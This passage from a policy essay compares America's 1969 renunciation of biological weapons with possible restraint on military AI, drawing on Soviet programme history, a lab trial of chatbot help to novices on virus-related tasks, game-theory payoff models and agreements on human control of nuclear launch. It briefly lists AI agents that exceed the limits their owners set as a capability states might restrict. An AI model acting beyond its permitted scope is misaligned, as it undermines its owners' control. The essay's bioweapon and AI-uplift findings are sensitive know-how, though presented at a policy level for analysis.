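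The real American programme may have influenced the Soviet Union more than the imaginary one did. In August 1967 the Soviet leadership issued a secret decree that described the American chemical and biological effort as extensive and successful, and called for matching preparations. Raymond Garthoff, a former intelligence analyst, found a reference to the decree in the index of a closed archive. Some Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that their government expanded its work in the 1950s mainly because of a book and an article by Theodor Rosebury, who had worked on the American wartime programme. Leitenberg writes that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one already visible in the American programme, and that the Soviet Union apparently copied American bomblets from published reports.

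This is good evidence for Meselson's claim that American research would make the weapons easier for others to develop and more attractive to them. But he had worried most about poor countries, and the main imitator was the Soviet Union, which had thousands of nuclear warheads.

### Scientists in need of a weapon

Institutional interests explain the timing of the expansion better than fear of the United States does. Soviet biology was weak in the 1960s. For decades, Stalin and then Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology in the early 1970s. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted young chemist, was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo. He apparently decided that his field would catch up with the West only if the military funded it.

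In 1970 or early 1971, Ovchinnikov reportedly wrote to the Central Committee urging it to apply the new biology to weapons. Pasechnik never saw the memorandum but heard about it from friends in the Academy of Sciences. Colleagues credited Ovchinnikov with saying that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas acknowledges the remark may be apocryphal, but several scientists he interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had little interest in biological weapons and wanted the money and influence they would bring.

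Yefim Smirnov, a general and former health minister who directed the programme for about three decades, championed it within the armed forces. In the late 1960s other officers thought it was achieving little, so he needed a new argument for it, which genetic engineering provided. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, left such matters to the Defence Ministry, and the programme was so secret that few officials knew enough to object.

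The American and Soviet governments could have held the same opinion of the weapons' military value and still made opposite decisions. In Washington, leading biologists had campaigned against the weapons, and the Secretary of Defense had sided with them. American biologists had generous civilian funding and did not need a military justification for their research. In Moscow, a leading scientist and a well-connected general both stood to gain from a larger programme.

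### What use did Soviet generals see in them?

Some Soviet officers shared the American judgment for a time. Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, said the programme was so unproductive in the late 1960s that the military command considered ending it. According to Zilinskas, most of the Defence Ministry's top officials had come to believe that nuclear weapons were far superior to chemical and biological ones. The advisers had likewise argued that biological weapons were redundant, and the Soviet officers seem to have reached that conclusion independently.

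In October 1969 the National Security Council staff knew of no nation that considered biological warfare important to its security. This was closer to the truth about Soviet thinking that autumn than the later history suggests, although the 1967 decree shows that the leadership was not indifferent. It was badly wrong as a guide to the next 20 years. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judge that American intelligence on the Soviet programme was still meagre and often of doubtful value in the 1970s.

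The interviewed scientists suggested several uses for biological weapons that might have persuaded the generals. After a nuclear war, the Soviet Union might have spread disease among American survivors to slow the country's recovery. In a more limited war, it might have attacked ports, airfields and depots far behind the front. Many of the scientists thought the real target was China, whose army and population were much larger than the Soviet Union's and whose troops had fought Soviet forces on the border in 1969.

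The American staff had foreseen the first of these uses as a possible Soviet threat, but thought the same use would probably be redundant for the United States. The Soviet General Staff believed that the United States was ahead in strategic weapons and would come out of a nuclear war in better condition. A government that expects to be weaker after a war has more reason to want another way to hurt its enemy. On this account, Moscow and Washington disagreed about the weapons partly because they expected different outcomes from a nuclear war.

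The account has a serious weakness, however. The Soviet Union had no confirmed means of delivering the weapons to the American mainland, so for most of the programme's life it could not have attacked the survivors there. The scientists were also either guessing or repeating what military colleagues had told them. Carus (2014), reviewing the history for *Science & Global Security*, wrote that almost nothing is known about how the Soviet military meant to use the weapons or what role it gave them. He found it hard to believe that such a large programme had produced so little military capability, and suspected that it had weapons nobody has yet identified.

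The Soviet government's willingness to pay for a large biological weapons programme does not prove that the weapons were worth having. The weapons could not deter anyone, because the government denied that they existed. According to the publisher's summary of the history by Leitenberg and colleagues, the research cost billions of roubles and "added nothing to the country's security".

The Joint Chiefs could still claim they were partly right. They had warned of technological surprise, and Zilinskas thinks the chance to surprise the United States with an agent it had no defence against was crucial to the Soviet decision. But keeping an American stockpile might only have helped the Soviet programme's supporters make their case.

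### Iraq, South Africa and the CIA

Iraq, which had powerful enemies and no nuclear weapons, is a closer match for the kind of country Meselson had in mind. Before the Gulf War of 1991, it filled about 25 missile warheads and more than 150 bombs with biological agents and toxins. It hid these weapons from United Nations inspectors until 1995, when Iraqi officials said they had meant them for retaliation if an enemy attacked Baghdad with nuclear weapons. Iraq never used them, and they did not prevent the American-led coalition from attacking, not least because a secret weapon is a poor deterrent. Still, Iraq's leaders clearly thought the weapons worth acquiring.

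South Africa's white minority government started a secret chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, in 1981. On the biological side, its scientists worked mainly on poisons and germs for killing individual opponents. South Africa was building nuclear bombs in the same years, but it could not use those to kill individuals without being traced.

The CIA had seen a similar use for toxins. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the agency had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and a little cobra venom, despite Nixon's order to destroy such stocks. The quantity had no military importance, but it was enough to kill many people one at a time. The discovery came too late to influence the Soviet decision of 1971, but it shows that even an American president could not be certain that his government had obeyed him.

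US officials in 1969 asked whether biological weapons would help win or deter a war. Their answer did not cover assassination, where a delayed effect may be an advantage because it gives the killer time to leave.

### What Washington alleges today

In its April 2025 arms control compliance report, the US State Department (2025) included sections on the conduct of China, North Korea, Iran and Russia under the Biological Weapons Convention. It accused North Korea of having a "dedicated, national-level offensive" programme (quoted in Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program*, 2025) and said the country had had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s.

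The department was equally definite that Russia maintains an offensive programme in violation of the Convention. Its accusation against China was less definite. The Washington Times (2025) summarised it as continued military research on microbes and toxins with potential uses in weapons, partly using artificial intelligence. The department also said that research in Iran raised concerns about that country's compliance.

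These are one government's allegations, and most of the evidence is secret. American intelligence underestimated the Soviet programme for years, then made the opposite mistake in 2002, when it reported that Iraq still had biological weapons. Inspectors found none after the 2003 invasion. Of the four cases, the plain accusations against North Korea and Russia therefore deserve more weight than the concerns about research that could have a peaceful purpose.

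If the allegations are even partly right, they count against a simple version of the 1969 argument, that a government with nuclear weapons will see biological weapons as redundant, because Russia, China and North Korea all have nuclear weapons. The American advisers had also relied on the strength of American conventional forces, which North Korea cannot match.

### Has new biology changed the weapons' value to states?

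The Soviet programme was the largest attempt so far to improve biological weapons with modern science, and its results were modest. Leitenberg reports that in 1990, after almost two decades of genetic research, the stockpile still consisted of conventional strains. Carus explains this by arguing that microbes are harder to engineer than atoms, because living organisms often gain or lose properties unexpectedly, while a weapon designer needs predictability above all. He considers making a biological weapon that causes mass death to be in many ways a harder scientific problem than making a nuclear one.

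Some advances in biology since 1990 could weaken the objections of 1969. Faster vaccine development might let an attacker protect its own population in advance, reducing the danger of the disease spreading back to it, though the same technology would later help the victims too. Better prediction of how an altered microbe behaves would make a weapon more reliable, but a government that wanted secrecy or had moral limits still could not test it on people.

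Other objections have hardly changed. Diseases still take time to incubate, the nuclear arsenals still exist, and contagious diseases are still very difficult to confine. Covid-19, for example, reached almost every country within months.

The strongest argument that biological weapons have become more useful to states concerns secret attacks. In 1969 the National Security Council staff dismissed covert biological attack as a means to strategic military aims. A government might now hope to damage a rival's economy with an outbreak that looked natural. But it would have little control over the result, and it could not use the attack to make demands without revealing that it was involved.

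Some leaders may not share the American judgment. In a newspaper essay of February 2012, Putin included "genetic" weapons among future arms that would be comparable in effect to nuclear weapons but politically more acceptable. Zilinskas considered this ominous and doubted that such a weapon could comply with the Convention. The essay is evidence of interest in such weapons but does not show that Russia had a working one.

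Artificial intelligence could help a state's scientists more than it helps beginners, because experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. AI systems have already sped up the work of trained researchers in some demonstrations. But faster research would not by itself make biological weapons act more quickly or add much to what a state's other weapons can do. The judgment of 1969 therefore still looks sound for a country with nuclear weapons and strong conventional forces, though it was never as strong for countries with neither.

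### Small groups

Terrorists do not need most of the qualities an army wants in a weapon. They may not care exactly who falls ill or when, and a weapon that fails nine times in ten could still serve their purpose. Nuclear retaliation hardly threatens a group with no territory. The advisers' finding that biological weapons had little military value is therefore little guide to the danger of terrorists using them.

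Lack of skill has been the main obstacle. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and some trained scientists, repeatedly tried to spread disease in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. The cult then turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. By contrast, the FBI attributed the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 to an experienced anthrax researcher at the Army's defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick. He died before he could stand trial, and a scientific panel later concluded that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove where the spores had come from.

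Specialists often attribute such failures to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing a task or watching others do it. A written protocol may not convey how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample uncontaminated. If AI systems can supply this knowledge, or help a beginner manage without it, the lack of it will be less of an obstacle.

### A laboratory trial of AI assistance

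The best direct evidence comes from an experiment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests were off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without a teacher on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

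The main test was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Few did in either group, and the results were far below what anyone had expected.

| Completion of the three central tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

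A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made participants perform worse, and the trial was too small to rule out substantial help. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to more than two and a half times it. With so few successes, the experiment had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other measures favoured the AI group. In that group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, one of the three central tasks, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves less confidence than the main result because they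 chose the analysis after the trial.

The trial gave mixed evidence about tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video conveys physical technique better than text. The AI users' opinion of the models also fell over the weeks. But growing cells, which depends on tacit skill, proved easier than specialists had expected, even for people without AI. The models helped least when they had to analyse genetic sequences, which they often got wrong.

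The experiment was in some ways easier than a terrorist's work would be, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. It was harder in other ways, since participants could not study at home or ask an expert, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

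Even modest help could matter if enough groups tried. If ten groups each had a 1 per cent chance of making a working weapon, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 10 per cent. If AI raised each group's chance to 1.4 per cent, the combined chance would rise to about 13 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the trial measured single laboratory tasks, which are only part of what an attack would require.

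The result is also dated. The participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and received GPT-5 only in the seventh of the eight weeks. Developers have since released much more capable systems, and people have had another year to learn how to use AI models. No one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of the 2026 models.

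## Would a finding of small strategic advantage make restraint on AI easier?

The United States gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union because officials expected to lose little. The same reasoning might apply to artificial intelligence (AI). Governments compete over AI partly because they expect it to bring a strategic advantage, a lasting gain in power over rivals. If experts showed that a particular AI capability brought little strategic advantage, a government would have less to fear from going without it. It might accept a treaty without inspections, as the United States did in 1974, or stop alone, as Nixon did.

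### Comparisons with biological arms control

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, tested a broader version of this idea on attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to the cluster munitions treaty of 2008. They concluded that a weapon's military value is the biggest influence on whether states want to control it, and that many successful agreements cover weapons that are not particularly effective. Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, two legal scholars whose work they build on, also found that effectiveness was arguably the most important factor. Scharre and Lamberth rate the Biological Weapons Convention "generally successful, with some exceptions", which is generous given the size of the Soviet programme.

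Their cases also show that low value is neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. Gas is useful in battle, if only because it forces the enemy to fight in masks, yet most states have refrained from using it. The United States and the Soviet Union valued nuclear missiles above all other weapons and still agreed to limit them. By contrast, the Hague conference of 1899 rejected a Russian proposal to ban submarines, even though many delegates thought they would be useful only for defending coasts and would mainly help countries that could not afford large navies. That estimate was badly wrong, and by 1915 German submarines were sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning.

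Scharre and Lamberth doubt that states could ban military AI as a whole. They compare AI to electricity, and think a rule of "no AI" would be about as workable as "no industrialization" would have been in the late 19th century. They see better prospects for limits on particular military uses. One obstacle they identify is AI's reputation among officers as a "game-changing" technology, which may make states reluctant to give up anything, even where the reputation is exaggerated. Where it is exaggerated, a sober assessment could help. But they note that states hesitate to give up a new technology before they know its military value. American officials in 1969 had results from almost 20 years of field trials, while anyone assessing future AI would have to judge systems that nobody has built.

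Later comparisons have mostly drawn on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 rather than the earlier US renunciation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, includes the Convention among the treaties that researchers use as models for controlling military AI. It reports that where formal verification looks impossible, researchers turn to the nuclear experience with shared norms, openness and communities of experts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes binding rules on the computing power behind advanced AI and treats the nuclear and chemical treaties as the strongest precedents for rules that need inspectors.

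*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines how states can leave such agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention has no end date, and a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it cites "extraordinary events". No party has done so, although the United States and Russia accuse each other of violations. This is weak evidence that the convention has succeeded, since a government that can cheat secretly has little reason to withdraw.

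Low military value may also not be enough to win the support of the leaders an agreement needs. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) considered a pledge by China, Russia and the United States not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons. It judged that the three presidents were unlikely to give the necessary support for now, even though all three countries have already renounced biological weapons.

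In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether. They argue that AI amplifies a state's power, that China would cheat on any agreement while American courts enforced it at home, and that inspectors could not verify compliance because the same model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein. According to their footnote, the AI model Claude wrote most of the section on verification. That is a reason to check the section's facts, but it does not refute the reasoning.

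Inspectors would have faced the same difficulty with biological weapons, and Iklé accepted a treaty without inspections because he thought the weapons were of little use. Dodge and Hochberg think AI is very valuable, so they can share his reasoning and reach the opposite conclusion about a treaty.

### Two games

A simple game-theory model can clarify how a weapon's strategic value affects restraint. Suppose two rival states can each build a weapon or abstain. Building costs 2 units. A state that builds alone gains an advantage, and its rival loses the same amount. If both build, the advantages cancel out and each state loses the 2 units it spent. The table shows the result for one state, with an advantage of 8 units and with none. All values are illustrative.

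| What the two states do | Result if the advantage is 8 | Result if the advantage is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only this state builds | 6 | −2 |
| Only the rival builds | −8 | 0 |
| Both build | −2 | −2 |

When the advantage is 8, each state prefers to build regardless of what the other does. If the rival abstains, a state gains 6 by building and 0 by abstaining. If the rival builds, it loses 2 by building and 8 by abstaining. So both states build, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, the usual model of an arms race.

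When the weapon gives no advantage, building it wastes 2 units, so each state prefers to abstain whatever the other does. Neither needs to trust the other or inspect its laboratories, because a state that cheated would harm only itself. American officials saw biological weapons in roughly this way by the end of 1969, which explains why Nixon could renounce them without a Soviet promise.

Governments cannot observe the advantage directly before a war, so they act on an estimate. An expert assessment can therefore change a government's choice even if the weapon, its cost and the rival's behaviour stay the same. A government that believed the advantage was 8 would build the weapon, but it would stop if its scientists persuaded it that the advantage was actually zero.

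However, the estimate has to fall below the cost of building. If it fell from 8 to 3, each state would still do better by building, whatever the other did. The government also has to be fairly confident in the estimate. Suppose it thinks there is a three in four chance that the weapon is worthless and a one in four chance that the advantage is 8. The expected advantage is then 2, equal to the cost of building. A finding that AI "probably" adds little might therefore not stop a government that fears it could add a lot.

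Rivals may also believe different assessments. If one government believes the advantage is zero and the other believes it is 8 units, the first abstains and the second builds, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did after 1972. The first government loses nothing if its experts are right, but 8 units if they are wrong.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use payoff tables of this kind to argue that states should not race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every mental task. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 3 if neither side races, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They then reduce the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because haste would raise the risks of losing control of AI, of misuse and of nuclear war. Finally,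 they reduce the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate everyone else.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the one that is better whatever the rival does. This is strictly correct, but in their final table racing is never worse than holding back. It does equally well if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a nervous government could still choose to race. They answer that a state can influence its rival through deterrence and cooperation, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race. They also ask for less than Nixon gave up, since a state that stops racing can keep building AI at a more careful pace.

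If doubts about the advantage reduced the payoff of racing alone further, from 3 to 2, each state would prefer to hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds a similar situation among competing companies. When the risk of a shared disaster is high relative to profits, each company prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the companies cannot monitor each other well, the result is a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that another will stop first. Verification would therefore matter much more in an agreement on dangerous AI than it did for biological weapons, which the United States did not want.

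### A benefit of 8

In the inequality used earlier for the proliferation argument, B < P × L, B is the benefit of keeping a capability, P is the increase in the chance that a hostile state acquires it, and L is the resulting loss. The greater the benefit, the higher P must be to justify renunciation. For a nearly useless weapon, P had to exceed only 2 percentage points. For an AI capability with a benefit of 8 and a potential loss of 10, P would have to exceed 80 percentage points. These values are again illustrative.

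Such a high threshold would be almost impossible to meet. If a rival already had a 25 per cent chance of developing the capability without help, P could not be more than 75 points. China already builds advanced AI models, so its chance of acquiring most capabilities without American help is probably well above 25 per cent. Meselson thought the fear of helping others was a good reason to give up biological weapons, but it would not justify giving up an AI capability this valuable.

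A finding of small strategic advantage could instead justify guarding the capability. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that states develop AI for their own armies and economies while keeping advanced chips and powerful models from terrorists and small hostile states. This approach is closer to the arms control agency's draft policy of 1966, which relied mainly on secrecy, than to Nixon's renunciation.

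Restraint could still be the better choice if the capability endangered the state that built it, which the inequality leaves out. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race to superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost every mental task, and assumes a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing. If a catastrophe did 50 units of harm, the expected loss would be 7.5 units, which would reduce the benefit from 8 to 0.5. P would then have to exceed only 5 points. In the model, the winner's advantage can range from none to total, and the paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. But a government that gave up AI because of its dangers might still think it extremely valuable, so unlike Nixon it would want proof that its rivals had stopped too.

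Strategic value is also only part of AI's benefit. Biological weapons had no civilian market, and the American government owned the laboratories, the production plant and the munitions, so Nixon could end the programme by order. Private companies build the leading AI models, and *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes them as able to alter global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules. A company that earns money from a model has reason to keep improving it even if the military sees no use for it.

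### How large is AI's advantage?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could give a state a very large advantage, though their examples are conjectures about future inventions. They compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They think less advanced AI could produce "superweapons" that let a state subdue its enemies without disturbing nuclear deterrence, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. The most advanced AI might locate nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence reliable, and so give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power.

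Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform economies over decades, because people and organisations adopt inventions slowly. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, drew a similar lesson from earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it unlikely that a country could quickly turn progress in AI into military dominance. On this view, armies will still need large numbers of drones and other weapons, which factories cannot produce as quickly as software can be produced.

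These arguments weaken the case for a sudden, decisive advantage, but they are not evidence that AI has little value. Electricity spread slowly too, and a country that had renounced it in 1900 would have been much weaker by 1940. A government that expected AI to follow the same path could be patient but would have no reason to give it up.

Cyber operations provide some of the best evidence of what AI already adds. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and web browser, including one that was 27 years old. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that a single company can now produce offensive cyber capability beyond what states can achieve. That goes further than the evidence, because the manually checked sample contained roughly 198 flaws, according to their own footnote. An attacker would also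 have to turn a flaw into a working attack on a defended network.

The results of a real campaign were more modest. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work in spying on about 30 companies and government bodies. The tool saved a great deal of skilled labour, but only about four of the intrusions, or 13 per cent, succeeded. Newer systems have since overtaken both the model and the tool, so these results probably understate what a state could do now.

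Even the modest result is more than the National Security Council staff could find in favour of lethal biological weapons. A spy agency can choose its targets, use the tool in peacetime and see the result at once. Nobody could now honestly say that AI in general has "no clearly defined military utility". The evidence also falls far short of showing that AI would give a state a strategic monopoly, but ruling out world domination is not enough to make restraint easy. In the payoff table, a state still prefers to build when the advantage is 3 and the cost is 2, and the advantage from present AI seems more likely to be in that range than at zero.

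### A short lead

Some evidence that seems to show a small advantage is about how long an advantage lasts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leading models by about four months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model, reportedly trained for under $6 million, that was good enough for many of the tasks people used leading American systems for. Dodge and Hochberg say large technology companies in China and the United States built it into their products within days or weeks.

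Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that leads in AI may stay short because a rival can train its own model on a better model's answers or steal that model outright. They doubt that AI companies will soon be able to stop a determined state from doing so. They also suggest that domination might require a very large gap. If AI progress consisted of numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

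If its lead would be short, a government has reason to expect less benefit from coming first. It could therefore be somewhat cautious, since a developer four months ahead could spend three of those months on safety tests and still be in front. But the capability could still be very valuable, and rivals may copy it quickly for that reason.

The difference matters most to a state that is thinking of stopping. If the leader stops and a rival four months behind continues at the same pace, the rival draws level after four months and is 20 months ahead after two years. The rival might advance more slowly with no leader to copy, so 20 months is probably too high, but it would still pull ahead. In the payoff table, a short lead reduces the 6 units a state gains by building alone, but not the 8 units it loses by staying out while its rival builds.

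A short lead also affects how the two sides see a proposed agreement. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China favours international controls partly because it is behind in AI models and the hardware to run them, and would gain if everyone else slowed down. An American government that accepted this would distrust a Chinese study finding that AI had little strategic value. Chinese officials might just as reasonably distrust an American study, as Soviet weapons scientists distrusted Nixon's announcement. An assessment is more persuasive when its sponsor makes a sacrifice by acting on it, but a country that is only a few months ahead can sacrifice little.

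### When an assessment speeds up a race

An honest assessment of AI might also find a large strategic advantage, just as the 1969 review found a use for chemical weapons. Such a finding would confirm the hopes of AI's supporters and could give governments a reason to hurry.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, and gave biological weapons and advanced AI as examples. Each state chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. But safety uses up effort that would otherwise improve its performance in the race. A disaster is worth 0 to both states, and winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that builds safely is worth 1 − η, where η, which they call "enmity", is how much worse this is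 than winning safely. The decisiveness of the race, m, is how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning.

Each state adds safety until the benefit of a safer victory no longer outweighs the smaller chance of winning. For two states that know they are equally capable, the payoff formula implies a safety level of 2 ÷ (m × η), capped at 1. The table uses m = 10, which represents a fairly decisive race.

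| Cost of losing (η) | Safety each state chooses (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

The percentages come from a simple model and are not forecasts, but their pattern supports the argument by analogy. If an assessment convinced both states that the harm from losing was 0.25 instead of 1, they would take much more care, even without a treaty. The same table shows that the opposite finding would be dangerous, because the chance of disaster would rise from 20 to 80 per cent if both states had believed the harm was 0.25 and learned that it was 1.

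Emery-Xu and colleagues mainly studied a different kind of information, about how capable each side is. They found that states compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, because extra haste is unlikely to change the result, but cut back on safety to win when they discover they are close. With m at 10 and η at 1, two equal states face an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If one is ahead by about 1.1 on the model's scale of capability, it can choose full safety and still win nine times in ten. The weaker state takes large risks but seldom wins, so the overall chance of disaster falls to about 9 per cent.

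Overall, they found public knowledge of both sides' capabilities more dangerous than secrecy only when the race was highly decisive. Estimates that put rival AI developers a few months apart could therefore be harmful if governments believed that a few months would settle who dominated the world. The same estimates would do much less harm if governments thought second place was nearly as good as first. An assessment that only compares the competitors might cause more alarm than one that also estimates how much winning is worth.

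A wide gap between rivals does not always encourage restraint either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, examines when a state that is behind will use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, that state holds back unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the paper also finds that a larger gap raises the risk when hostility is high.

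Governments may also respond to an alarming assessment with force. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state that fears a rival's strategic monopoly to sabotage the rival's AI projects, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They hope the threat of sabotage will deter anyone from trying to dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such deterrence might buy time, but warn that it could escalate to nuclear war, particularly if a government attacked a data centre after misjudging what was inside it.

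A race can also start from a mistaken belief. American scientists hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because they did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

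## Which AI capabilities could states give up on the same grounds?

AI as a whole is too useful for a government to give up as Nixon gave up biological weapons, but some uses of it may be of little enough value to give up. Nixon, too, gave up only the classes of weapon his officials valued least.

Six conditions made it easier for the United States to give up biological weapons in 1969. The weapons added little to the American nuclear arsenal, and commanders could not control their effects. Weaker countries stood to gain more from them than the United States did. The government could close the weapons programme without closing vaccine laboratories or drug factories. In Washington, only the Joint Chiefs defended the weapons, and they did not fight hard for them. And American officials thought they could tolerate Soviet cheating, because nuclear weapons would still deter an attack.

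The table applies these conditions to four things a state might give up or restrict:

- the authority of an AI system to launch nuclear weapons
- AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that exceed the limits their owners set
- general access to the strongest AI tools for breaking into computers
- the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, as a whole

"Yes" means that the case resembles biological weapons in 1969. The ratings are judgments, and some are open to dispute.

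| Condition | AI authority over nuclear launch | Agents that exceed their scope | General access to the strongest cyber tools | Frontier AI as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little added value | Mostly: submarines already make retaliation likely | No: the fault has no value, but the agents do | Partly: the state keeps the tools, but other defenders lose them | No: large military and civil value |
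| Poor control | Yes: a false alarm could start a war | Yes, until developers fix it | Yes: nobody can recall a tool that has spread | Partly: developers control today's models imperfectly |
| Greater benefit to weaker actors | Yes: a small arsenal is easier to destroy before its owner can fire | Unclear | Yes: criminals and small states gain most | No: the leading countries gain most so far |
| Separable from civil uses | Yes: it has none | No: the same agents do office work | Partly: defenders look for the same flaws as attackers | No |
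| Weak domestic defenders | Yes: few people openly ask for it | No: companies want to sell agents | Partly: companies can still sell to vetted customers | No: companies, investors and the President |
| Tolerable cheating | Mostly: copying the cheat would protect nobody | Partly: a rival's agents can harm outsiders | Only if defenders repair flaws quickly | No, unless states can detect it and catch up in time |

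### Nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. They did not agree to inspections, which would have required each to let its rival examine the computers that control its nuclear forces.

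An automatic launch system would be most useful if an enemy killed a country's leaders before they could order retaliation. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for that situation in the 1980s. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to send the final order. The United States has less need of such a system because its missile submarines would probably survive a first strike. China's submarine force is smaller and easier to find, so China can be less confident that its submarines would survive.

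Some strategists see value in automation. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019, in the online journal War on the Rocks, that faster missiles were leaving the President too little time to decide. They proposed an AI system that could detect an attack and order a response chosen in advance. But a faster response helps only if the attack is real. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm.

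Cheating by another country would be dangerous, but it would not give the United States a reason to do the same. If China secretly automated its decisions to launch missiles, the risk of accidental war would rise, and automating American launch decisions would raise it further. The same reasoning applied to biological weapons in 1969, because an American stockpile could not have protected anyone from a disease spread by the Soviet Union.

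The countries with the most to gain from automation are the least likely to give it up. North Korea has a small arsenal, and its 2022 law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. A promise between the United States and China does not bind North Korea.

The 2024 statement remains the clearest commitment on the subject. Presidents Trump and Xi reached a broader but only oral understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. (Trump's government calls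 AI "super intelligence", or SI.) Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency, which reported only that Xi had spoken of keeping AI under human control.

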